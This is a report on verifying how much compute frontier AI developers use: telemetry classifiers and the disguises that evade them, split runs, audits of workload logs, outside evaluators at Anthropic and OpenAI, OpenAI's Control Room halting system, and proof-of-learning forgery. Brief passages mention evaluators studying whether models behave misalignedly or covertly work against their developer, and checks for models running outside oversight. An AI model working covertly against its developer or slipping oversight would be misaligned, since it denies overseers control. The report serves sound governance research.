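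The evidence available to Heim and colleagues was encouraging but limited. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing system could distinguish ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. But in such studies, researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and had not tried to disguise them. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

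Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, studied how to detect training when the customer tries to hide it. They used nine readings that NVIDIA chips provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Collecting these readings doesn't slow the job, whereas an earlier method using a detailed profiling tool added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to detect whether a chip was being used for training. On 30-second stretches of data, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training and mistaking about 3% of other work for training.

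Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. New disguises often worked at first. In the second round, the original classifier's detection rates for them ranged from 0% to 91%. Once retrained on examples of the new disguises, the classifier detected all of them. As a fairer test, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises out of the training data at a time and tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 95.2%, excluding attacks designed with knowledge of the classifier. For those attacks, detection of unfamiliar versions fell to between 43% and 87%. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Their classifier is public, so a provider would need its own secret version.

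Jobs spread over several chips were easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the traffic between chips revealed them. This is promising for large runs, but the jobs used at most eight chips, and the whole dataset covers only about 117 GPU-hours. Nobody has shown that the result holds for a cluster of 50,000 chips running a developer's own software. The 3% false alarm rate may also matter more than it seems. The false alarms probably come from particular kinds of job that resemble training. If so, the same honest customers would trigger an alarm every day, and a provider couldn't remove the errors by averaging over a day, as it could if they were random.

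Reinforcement learning (RL) is a harder problem, and Rahman and Tajdari don't address it. The types of training they list are supervised learning, distributed training and fine-tuning. In RL, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which is the same operation as answering a customer. A classifier could correctly label the chips generating those attempts as running inference. But if the model generated ten tokens for each one it trained on, the classifier would miss more than three quarters of the compute that Erben and colleagues count as training.

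The provider also has to be able to trust the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume a customer who controls its own programs but not the machine's underlying software. A customer who also controlled that software could supply false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe to the outside of the chip's power supply, and reached 97% accuracy. Providers already record power for whole clusters, but perhaps not often enough. Using simulated data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter on a whole site could detect at least 96% of undisguised training if it took readings at least twice a second.

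A classifier with this level of accuracy is useful for deciding which customers to question. It is much riskier to subtract everything it labels "not training" from the total and sign the remainder as a maximum, because each training job it missed would make the signed figure too low.

### Split runs and the identity of customers

A developer could also keep each provider's count low by dividing a run among several accounts or companies. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could detect split runs. Their argument builds on the proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud*, of which Fist was also a lead author.

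If a developer splits a training run into parts and runs them one after another, each part may stay under the limit on total computation, but the rate of computing is as high as for a single run. Seferis and Fist would therefore limit the rate as well as the total, so that training a frontier model within the rate limit would take at least three years. They assume that no developer would wait that long. If the parts run at the same time, they have to exchange updates, and the providers could look for regular traffic between them. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced this traffic about 500-fold, though with only four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. They think that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic at frontier scale. They concede that their method fails if a developer can train the parts almost independently and join them at the end.

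Seferis and Fist argue from stated assumptions, without a trial on real records. Their speed limit would catch many companies. Spreading 10²⁶ FLOP over three years gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the 16-bit peak of some 1,070 H100s. The EU's threshold gives about 107 H100s. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to 2,300 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, which would put it well over both limits. Tan judges that this is enough chips for fine-tuning but orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs, on the grounds that few companies can pay for frontier training. But at these limits, inspectors would also visit many companies that can't pay for it.

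Adding up the parts also requires providers to know that several accounts belong to one customer, and to share what they know with each other or a central body. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which are routine in banking, require a company to establish its customers' identities. For compute, Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could record a large customer's corporate structure, ultimate owners and purpose for the rental. The checks can be thorough because there would be few such customers. They can still fail because, as Tan notes, a shell company can conceal who owns a customer and a virtual private network can disguise where its users are.

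The United States came close to adopting such rules. Executive Order 14110 directed American cloud providers to identify and report foreign customers training highly capable models, and the Department of Commerce proposed detailed regulations in early 2024. Domestic developers were to report their own runs, with no check by the provider. The order's revocation in January 2025 removed this basis for the rules. The government also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation on the export and use of advanced chips, and had not yet issued a replacement, according to a 2026 law-firm advisory on Mondaq. In June 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government, though they probably collected some of it for their largest customers.

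The Remote Access Security Act would change part of this by treating the rental of computing power as an export. If the Department of Commerce then issued regulations, providers would have to verify that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed. Tan reported in May 2026 that the House of Representatives had passed a revised version, after an earlier one stalled in the Senate. But the bill is meant to keep restricted buyers, mainly Chinese ones, from using American chips. A provider could comply fully by checking who its customers were, without working out how much training they had done.

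### Developers with several suppliers, or none

A provider's statement is most informative when the developer rents all its chips from one independent company, but the leading developers don't do this. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays Fortune's account of Anthropic's stock market prospectus, the company gets its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also signed a series of agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026. Anthropic's own software distributes work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD.

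Each of these suppliers could sign an accurate statement that covered only a fraction of Anthropic's usage. Adding up all four would give a maximum for the computing power Anthropic rented, if the statements covered the same dates and used comparable peak speeds for very different chips. The verifier would also need to know that there were four suppliers, and in this case the list comes from Anthropic. A KYC register that every provider reported to would supply the list independently, but none exists.

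Buying from several providers also makes split runs harder to recognise. A company could generate RL attempts on one provider's chips and update the weights on another's just to save money. Seferis and Fist treat traffic between training jobs at different providers as suspicious, but some of that traffic may be normal for a developer whose software routinely spreads work across clouds.

It is hard to say how independent these suppliers are. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer, such as Amazon with Anthropic or Microsoft with OpenAI, has an unusually strong incentive to join in false reporting. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it, which gives them less reason to lie on its behalf. But Anthropic would have good reason to object if Google began classifying its workloads closely enough to learn the timing and length of its training runs.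 Suppliers who are also rivals are therefore better placed to certify an overall total than the detailed breakdown needed to catch an understatement.

Google trains its models in data centres it builds for itself, so a provider's statement about them would come from Google, with no outside customer's invoice to check it against. Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by describing its training as internal use. For such companies, they propose extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps operating licences. They also suggest that governments spot-check providers and keep a register of advanced chips that change hands. The register would also have to include the TPUs that Google keeps for its own use and never sells.

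Anthropic is moving some way in the same direction with a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, under which partners will supply the land, power and data-centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Depending on how the contracts divide the work, a partner may know little more than which servers are in the building and how much electricity they use. The advisory on Mondaq recommends that companies hosting other people's chips find out which chips they have, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose, because American export controls may make the hosts liable. A host that followed this advice could use the number of chips and hours to certify a maximum amount of computation, but it would have no data of its own for measuring utilisation or classifying the work.

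### Data centres outside Europe

The European Commission also faces a legal obstacle. Erben and colleagues consider provider records a technically feasible check on the AI Act's compute threshold, because cloud companies already gather much of the data, but they expect more trouble with the law. They cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres lie outside Europe, so the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or reach agreements with other governments, above all the United States. The estimate counts data centres, not chips, so it doesn't show how much of the world's frontier training takes place outside Europe, though OpenAI's largest run took place in Texas.

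International data-sharing agreements are difficult even between allies. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. They suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's country, which would pass on some of the information. A provider could also keep the records private and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would expose fewer trade secrets but leave the regulator relying on the provider's judgement.

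Given these difficulties, Erben and colleagues think a voluntary scheme is worth considering. The Commission would encourage developers to request usage data from their cloud companies and submit it as proof of compliance, though the cloud companies could refuse. The scheme would avoid most of the legal problem, because the customer is asking for data about itself, and could begin without new legislation. It would suit a small developer that wanted to show it was below the threshold.

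Relying on suppliers' statements would work less well against a developer with something to hide, which could leave one out. The Commission could make this riskier by asking every developer to list all its suppliers, and any chips of its own, when it notifies the Commission of a run. A missing statement would then be obvious, and leaving a supplier off the list would be a false declaration. But a developer that never notifies the Commission would not have to provide a list, and one that has understated its run has no reason to volunteer the records.

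## Developers' own workload logs and the auditors who read them

A developer can tell which job ran on which chip, while a cloud provider can count the chips it rents to the developer but usually can't match them to jobs. Assigning tens of thousands of chips by hand would be impractical, so engineers submit each job to a program called a scheduler and state how many chips the job needs. The scheduler waits until enough chips are free, starts the job, and releases the chips when the job ends. To do that, it has to keep track of who submitted the job, which machines it ran on, and when it started and stopped. Developers also use these records themselves, for example to divide costs between teams and work out why a job failed.

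To check a declared run, an auditor would find every job in the developer's workload logs that belongs to it and add up the GPU-hours. There may be hundreds of jobs, because a run restarts from a checkpoint after each fault. The developer wrote the logs as well as the declaration, but thousands of entries made day by day are harder to falsify than a single total.

To find an undeclared run, an auditor adds up all the GPU-hours the developer reports and compares the total with what its owned and rented chips could supply. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could supply 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. The logged jobs account for 30.9 million, and the developer lists another 2.35 million as idle or under repair. That leaves about 350,000 GPU-hours unexplained, roughly what 1,000 chips could supply in two weeks. The explanation may be mundane, such as newly delivered chips that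 nobody has installed yet, and an auditor on site can check.

The list of chips has to come from a source other than the scheduler, such as purchase records and cloud bills, because auditors comparing the list with the scheduler's logs wouldn't notice a chip missing from both. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's job into checking that the computing power the auditor can see is doing what the company claims and checking that no chips have been left out. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants frontier developers to slow down. His best guess is that nearly every rule for slowing development requires both checks, even a rule that never mentions compute, because a company could break it using chips that nobody is monitoring.

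### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

A week after Lifland's post, Dean and Larsen (2026), also writing for the AI Futures Project, proposed a procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log its workloads, classify them, add them up and disclose the result, which a third-party auditor would then verify.

The log would cover all the compute the company uses. Each entry would give the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also list the code and datasets. In a made-up example, one employee's job uses 96,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, with a training script and a dataset called "web-mix-v9". For jobs that run a finished model, the company would record which model it was, how many tokens it processed and whether any of this was used in training. The company would also keep transcripts,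 except where it has promised to retain no data.

The entry for a research job would also link to any other jobs that job started. This would help with reinforcement learning (RL), where a cloud provider can mistake chips generating attempts for chips serving customers. An auditor with the log could follow the links from the training job to the jobs generating its attempts, and count them all as one run.

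Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sort the jobs by purpose, mainly by whether they make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen would count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the distinction is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. AI systems and people would do the sorting together.

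This step removes some of compute's appeal to regulators. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a 2025 paper, quotes an argument that cost and compute are useful measures because they are quantifiable and outsiders can verify them. That is true of GPU-hours, but whether an experiment in making models more honest also makes them more capable is a matter of opinion, and the company knows most about it.

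The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give one example for a company developing at full speed and another for a company that has moved computing power away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
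| Other serving of customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The disclosure would also explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. To discourage mislabelling, the company would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include some of it 96% of the time. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

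Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect a chief executive who could be liable for the figures to want to check them carefully before publication.

Readers can learn little about any one run from a published table of shares. The 64% could be a single enormous run or a thousand experiments. A company could also pause training on one model and give the chips to another, as OpenAI largely did in August 2026, and the table would hardly change. The details of individual runs are in the underlying log, so a regulator who wanted to check a run's compute, data or progress would need an auditor to answer questions from the log as well as approve the totals.

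Dean and Larsen don't think their baseline method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that has promised to slow down when its rivals may not have is under much more pressure to cheat than one that only publishes its allocation. Their diagram shows seven kinds of attack, five between the chips and the database and two between the database and the public disclosure. They are particularly worried about work on computing power outside the company and about miscategorized capabilities work, because both can happen without explicit deception.

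Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. They reached that figure by argument, and it assumes that companies would accept the extra measures and that these would work. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, they say they published relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

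If an error of 6% means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could conceal the work of 6,000. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, those chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 48 days. The audit would give a fair picture of how the company uses its compute, but it could not rule out an undeclared run above that threshold. It would also be a loose check on the 15% cap on capabilities work that Larsen and Dean discuss, because a company reporting 15% might be at 21%, which is 40% over the limit.

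### OpenAI's Control Room

At least one developer already has part of such a log. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that tracks the work of models across its research infrastructure and can stop that work. According to The Insider, every research task, including RL experiments, tests and data-processing jobs, gets its own identifier. Before a model produces any output, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if OpenAI has halted the task. Generation can continue for up to 35 seconds after a decision to intervene because the software briefly stores earlier permissions.

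If Control Room fails, research on frontier models stops until it is working again. OpenAI planned to extend this to its other research. The company also searches continually for models running outside the system, which is an internal version of Lifland's second check.

OpenAI built Control Room for safety, but its records could help test a claim about a pause. An auditor could list the RL tasks that were active before the pause, see when OpenAI halted them, and check whether new tasks with similar code appeared elsewhere. Ordinary pre-training is harder to check because the model generates no output, so a check at the point of generation wouldn't necessarily catch it. An identifier doesn't give the number of chips, so the auditor would also need to match it to the scheduler's records. Both sets of records belong to OpenAI, and The Insider's account describes no role for outsiders in reading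 them.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reported on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

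METR has used its access to study how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its main result, reported in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in previous years, and that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff saw measurements of pre-training and RL, the compute used for training in each area, forecasts for future models, and interviews. These details come from uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report on a site that reposts other publishers' work.

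With that material, METR could probably tell whether a public statement about the size of a run matched Anthropic's internal figures. Without the architecture, it might not know the number of active parameters and would then have to rely on the hardware formula alone. But METR's task was to explain a trend, and it used Anthropic's measurements as evidence. Nobody appears to have given it the separate job of tracing those measurements back to the chips.

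OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator and developer | Question | Access | Claims the access could help test |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much does AI speed up AI research? | Training and compute measurements, forecasts, interviews | Compute and progress, against internal figures |
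| METR at OpenAI | Did the largest RL run so far produce misaligned behaviour? | Samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts and monitoring records | Progress of that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, some researchers | Data and progress, in part |
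| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are the tests of behaviour after training? | Selected models, the tests and their results, some researchers | Almost none |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What is happening inside models during training? | Model internals | Perhaps progress |

METR's work on the RL run comes closest to checking a run from the inside. If the checkpoints have dates and step numbers, METR could confirm that the run had reached a certain step by a certain day. To estimate the compute used, it would also need to know how many chips were generating attempts. Apollo could check whether the training data it received included a particular dataset, but it would need the complete data to show that OpenAI used nothing else. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

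None of these evaluators is assigned to confirm how much compute a run used, what data went into it or how far it has progressed. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An announced pause in training is one such commitment, and the records that would confirm it are in the building where the evaluators work.

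### OpenAI's perplexity figures

A few days later OpenAI published training figures that developers normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the log-perplexity of the company's models after pre-training, going back to GPT-3.5. He wants developers to agree on limits based on such a measure.

Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, the software takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then averages over the whole text:

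*log-perplexity = −(sum of log p) ÷ number of tokens*

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to guessing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 is equivalent to guessing among about 2.1.

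The rate of improvement drew the most attention. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Outsiders can't recalculate these figures, because the test text comes from OpenAI's private code. They can only check whether the figures fit the company's other statements. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) tried this in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, where the line bends, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimated that the next large improvement came five or six months later. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, so there was time for one. The figures are therefore consistent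 with the public hints, but gw had to guess which model was which and offers this only as the default explanation until a better one appears.

Perplexity doesn't show how much compute a developer used, because better data or methods also lower the score. It also measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, although post-training had greatly improved the models. He also notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which alone would alter the score. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and OpenAI concedes that the test uses a small amount of text.

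The measure would be more useful to a verifier who had the checkpoints. At the speeds Meta reported, sixteen H100s could run a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B over a million tokens in about two minutes. The verifier could choose text the developer had never seen and use it to score dated checkpoints from the same run. A score that kept falling would show that training was continuing. Two identical checkpoints dated two weeks apart would support a claim that training had stopped, as long as the developer hadn't continued from a copy. OpenAI has published one score per model, so its figures don't track a run in progress.

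### How far an audit can go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the highest level, they can rule out materially significant deception. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

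Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation and staff interviews among the things auditors should have access to, so an ordinary reconciliation of job logs with chip inventories might fit into an AAL-2 audit. Dean and Larsen's 6% is more ambitious because it is supposed to hold while the company has strong reasons to cheat. That sounds much closer to the levels that Brundage and colleagues thought were out of reach in January. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so the auditor would have to keep coming back during a run of several months.

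The best reason to put auditors inside the company is that they can ask follow-up questions on the spot. If a regulator receives a table with 350,000 GPU-hours missing, it can write to ask why, but the company may then have weeks to prepare its answer. An auditor on site can ask the engineer who runs the cluster, compare the answer with the repair records and then ask someone else. Employees who have to invent explanations separately, without time to prepare, will find it harder to keep them consistent.

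Global Security Mag collected reactions to METR's arrangement with Anthropic from people in computer security. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and said six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. His objection applies less to compute than to safety in general, because software can add up a database and six people could investigate the largest discrepancies. But they could not read the code behind every job to check its label.

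Redactions make an audit harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. A developer would have a plausible reason to redact compute and progress figures, because they are among the things competitors would most like to know. An auditor could still publish a conclusion, such as "the reported total is correct to within 10%", without giving the total. Apollo's terms at OpenAI also prevent it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

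The evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators get access, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, using credits that OpenAI paid for. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for cooling-off periods between industry and auditing jobs, and for other ways of paying for audits. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit from a larger market for audits but also know these problems first-hand. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

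Employees provide another check that doesn't depend on the company's choice of auditor. A large undeclared run needs people to build the dataset, keep the chips working and pay the electricity bill. Any of them could report it, even if no auditor knew the building existed. They could also expose what Dean and Larsen call internal conspiracies, which the company's leaders don't know about. Whistleblowers are less useful for checking a reported total, because few people see a whole run and an engineer may not know what the company told the regulator.

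Speaking up is also risky. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, he thinks they may discourage others from talking to evaluators. All three have criticised the new agreements, which they say make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that protection for whistleblowers at AI companies could win large majorities in both parties in the next Congress, but he is less sure of this than of support for export controls.

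## Training transcripts and re-running parts of the run

A scheduler's log can show that 16,000 chips spent a week on a job labelled "pre-training", but the label comes from the developer. A verifier can test the label by repeating part of the work. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a verifier with a full record of the steps can load a saved checkpoint, run the next hundred steps on its own chips, and check whether it reaches the developer's next checkpoint.

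This record, called a training transcript, consists of the code, the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, the random seeds (numbers that fix the software's random choices) and the checkpoints. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), each checkpoint includes the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in the data and in its schedule of settings, as well as the weights. If any of these additions were missing, a verifier could repeat an honest developer's steps and still get different weights.

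### Proof-of-learning

The best-known scheme of this kind is proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They had two uses in mind: the owner of a stolen model could prove that it had trained the model, and someone who divided training among untrusted computers could check their work. The procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which data it used in each step, and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of those data.
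2. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it or has it time-stamped. This is the commitment. If the developer changed the record later, it would no longer match.
3. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment (the stretch of training between two checkpoints) and chooses some segments to repeat.
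5. For each chosen segment, the verifier obtains the data, checks them against their hashes, loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the steps. It accepts the segment if its own weights end up within a set distance of the developer's later checkpoint.

The developer can keep its dataset private until the last step, and even then it hands over only the data for the chosen segments.

The third step is meant to stop a developer from taking a finished model, training it a little more, and presenting the result as a complete short run. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so Jia and colleagues use a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. On average, ResNet-20 failed the test after only seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both image-recognition networks were barely better than guessing. A developer that starts from an existing model has to supply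 a proof for that model too. RL usually begins with a pre-trained model, so a complete transcript of an RL run would have to cover pre-training too.

In the fourth step, Jia and colleagues choose the segments in which the weights moved furthest. Honest updates tend to be small, so they expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see in large updates. But a developer who knows this rule can try to keep the weight changes in its false segments small. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) had already proposed a similar scheme that checks randomly chosen segments. Berghoff stresses that the developer must not know beforehand which segments the verifier will check.

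### How many segments to check

Random choice makes it possible to calculate the chance of catching a false transcript. Suppose that a share *f* of the segments is false. One randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, so a single check misses the falsehood with that probability. If the verifier makes *k* checks, they all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

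*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

If a run has 10,000 equal segments and 1% of them are false, a verifier who re-runs 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, using 3% of the run's compute. If 10% of the segments are false, re-running 29 gives the same chance with about a tenth of that compute. Small falsehoods are much harder to catch. In Berghoff's example, 5 of 2,500 segments are false, and a verifier who checks 50 misses them all 90% of the time. If only one segment in 10,000 were false, a verifier who checked 300 would find it 3% of the time.

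The total number of segments isn't in the formula, but it strongly affects how much of the run the verifier has to repeat. If the same run had only 1,000 segments, catching a 1% falsehood 95% of the time would take about 260 checks, or 26% of the run's compute. (The formula gives 300 because it allows for drawing the same segment twice, which makes little difference with 10,000 segments.) A developer therefore has to save checkpoints often to keep sampling to a small share of the run's compute.

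Re-running even 3% of a large run takes a lot of computation. If Meta had divided the training of Llama 3.1 405B into 10,000 segments, each would have contained about 115 steps and taken 3,100 GPU-hours. Repeating 300 of them would take 38 days on 1,024 H100s. At ten bytes per parameter (two for the weight and eight for the optimiser's averages), each checkpoint would occupy about 4 terabytes, and all 10,000 would occupy 40 petabytes. The developer could save space by keeping a hash for every segment but only some of the checkpoints. If the verifier asked for a checkpoint that hadn't been kept, the developer would recreate it from the nearest earlier one.

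The calculation also assumes that the segments are equal. Berghoff warns that a developer could misstate the number of steps in a segment, and that a verifier can't be sure of the number without repeating it. A developer that wanted to understate the size of its run could in principle hide a lot of training in one segment, which random checks would probably miss. The weights would usually change much more in such a segment, so it makes sense to check the largest updates as well as a random sample, though Berghoff notes that a developer might be able to disguise the large change.

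Xia and colleagues tested a mixture of this kind. Their system ranks training steps by sudden changes in the reported loss (the model's prediction error) and by the size of the weight update. It checks some of the most unusual steps, plus others chosen at random. In 200-step runs on 7-billion-parameter models, the most unusual steps included 9 of the 15 in which the researchers had altered the learning rate (which controls how large each update is), but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update.

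This had a large effect on how long the audits took. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks to give at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step, then timed the audits on a smaller model. Compared with purely random checks, the mixture took 49% and 67% less time in two tests with altered learning rates, but 38% more in a test with skipped updates. They knew where the false steps were when they set the number of checks, which a real auditor would not. An auditor can use unusual readings to decide where else to look, but its random checks alone should be enough to reach its target chance of selecting a false step.

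### Why identical steps give different results

All these odds hold only if checking a false segment always reveals that it is false. Telling false segments from genuine ones is not simple, because repeating a genuine segment usually doesn't give exactly the same weights.

Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel calculations, and different chips split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, say that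 delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order.

Other differences come from the design of the chip and its software. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Chips also differ in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero, and the same seed can produce different random numbers on different chips. Common training software has a "deterministic" mode that makes a machine repeat its own results, but it doesn't make different kinds of chip produce the same results.

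Each discrepancy is tiny, but the next step starts from it, so the difference becomes very large over a whole run. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 twice with the same starting weights and data order, and measured the difference in weights as a percentage of the difference between two independently trained models. It was about 0.1% after one step and about 96% after a full run, so the repeat was almost as different as an unrelated model. Deterministic mode reduced the final difference to 57%, but made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It brought no similar reduction in the weight difference for ResNet-50.

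The verifier repeats short segments and accepts a result that is close enough. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the behaviour of GPUs, explains that a verifier can't reject every mismatch, because even a correct computation may not match exactly. But the tolerance also helps a forger, who only needs to get close enough. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a transcript would take at least as much work as training the model, but later papers produced false transcripts that the original test accepted. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the errors that differences between chips introduce.

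Jia and colleagues also addressed a narrower problem than a regulator faces. They were concerned with forgeries that take less work than training, since a thief who had to repeat all the work would gain nothing. A developer that wants to hide some of its data may be willing to do extra work to produce a false transcript.

### Checking the training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. They aim to stop any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more compute than the original run. They don't claim a mathematical guarantee, and they describe their methods as an initial proposal.

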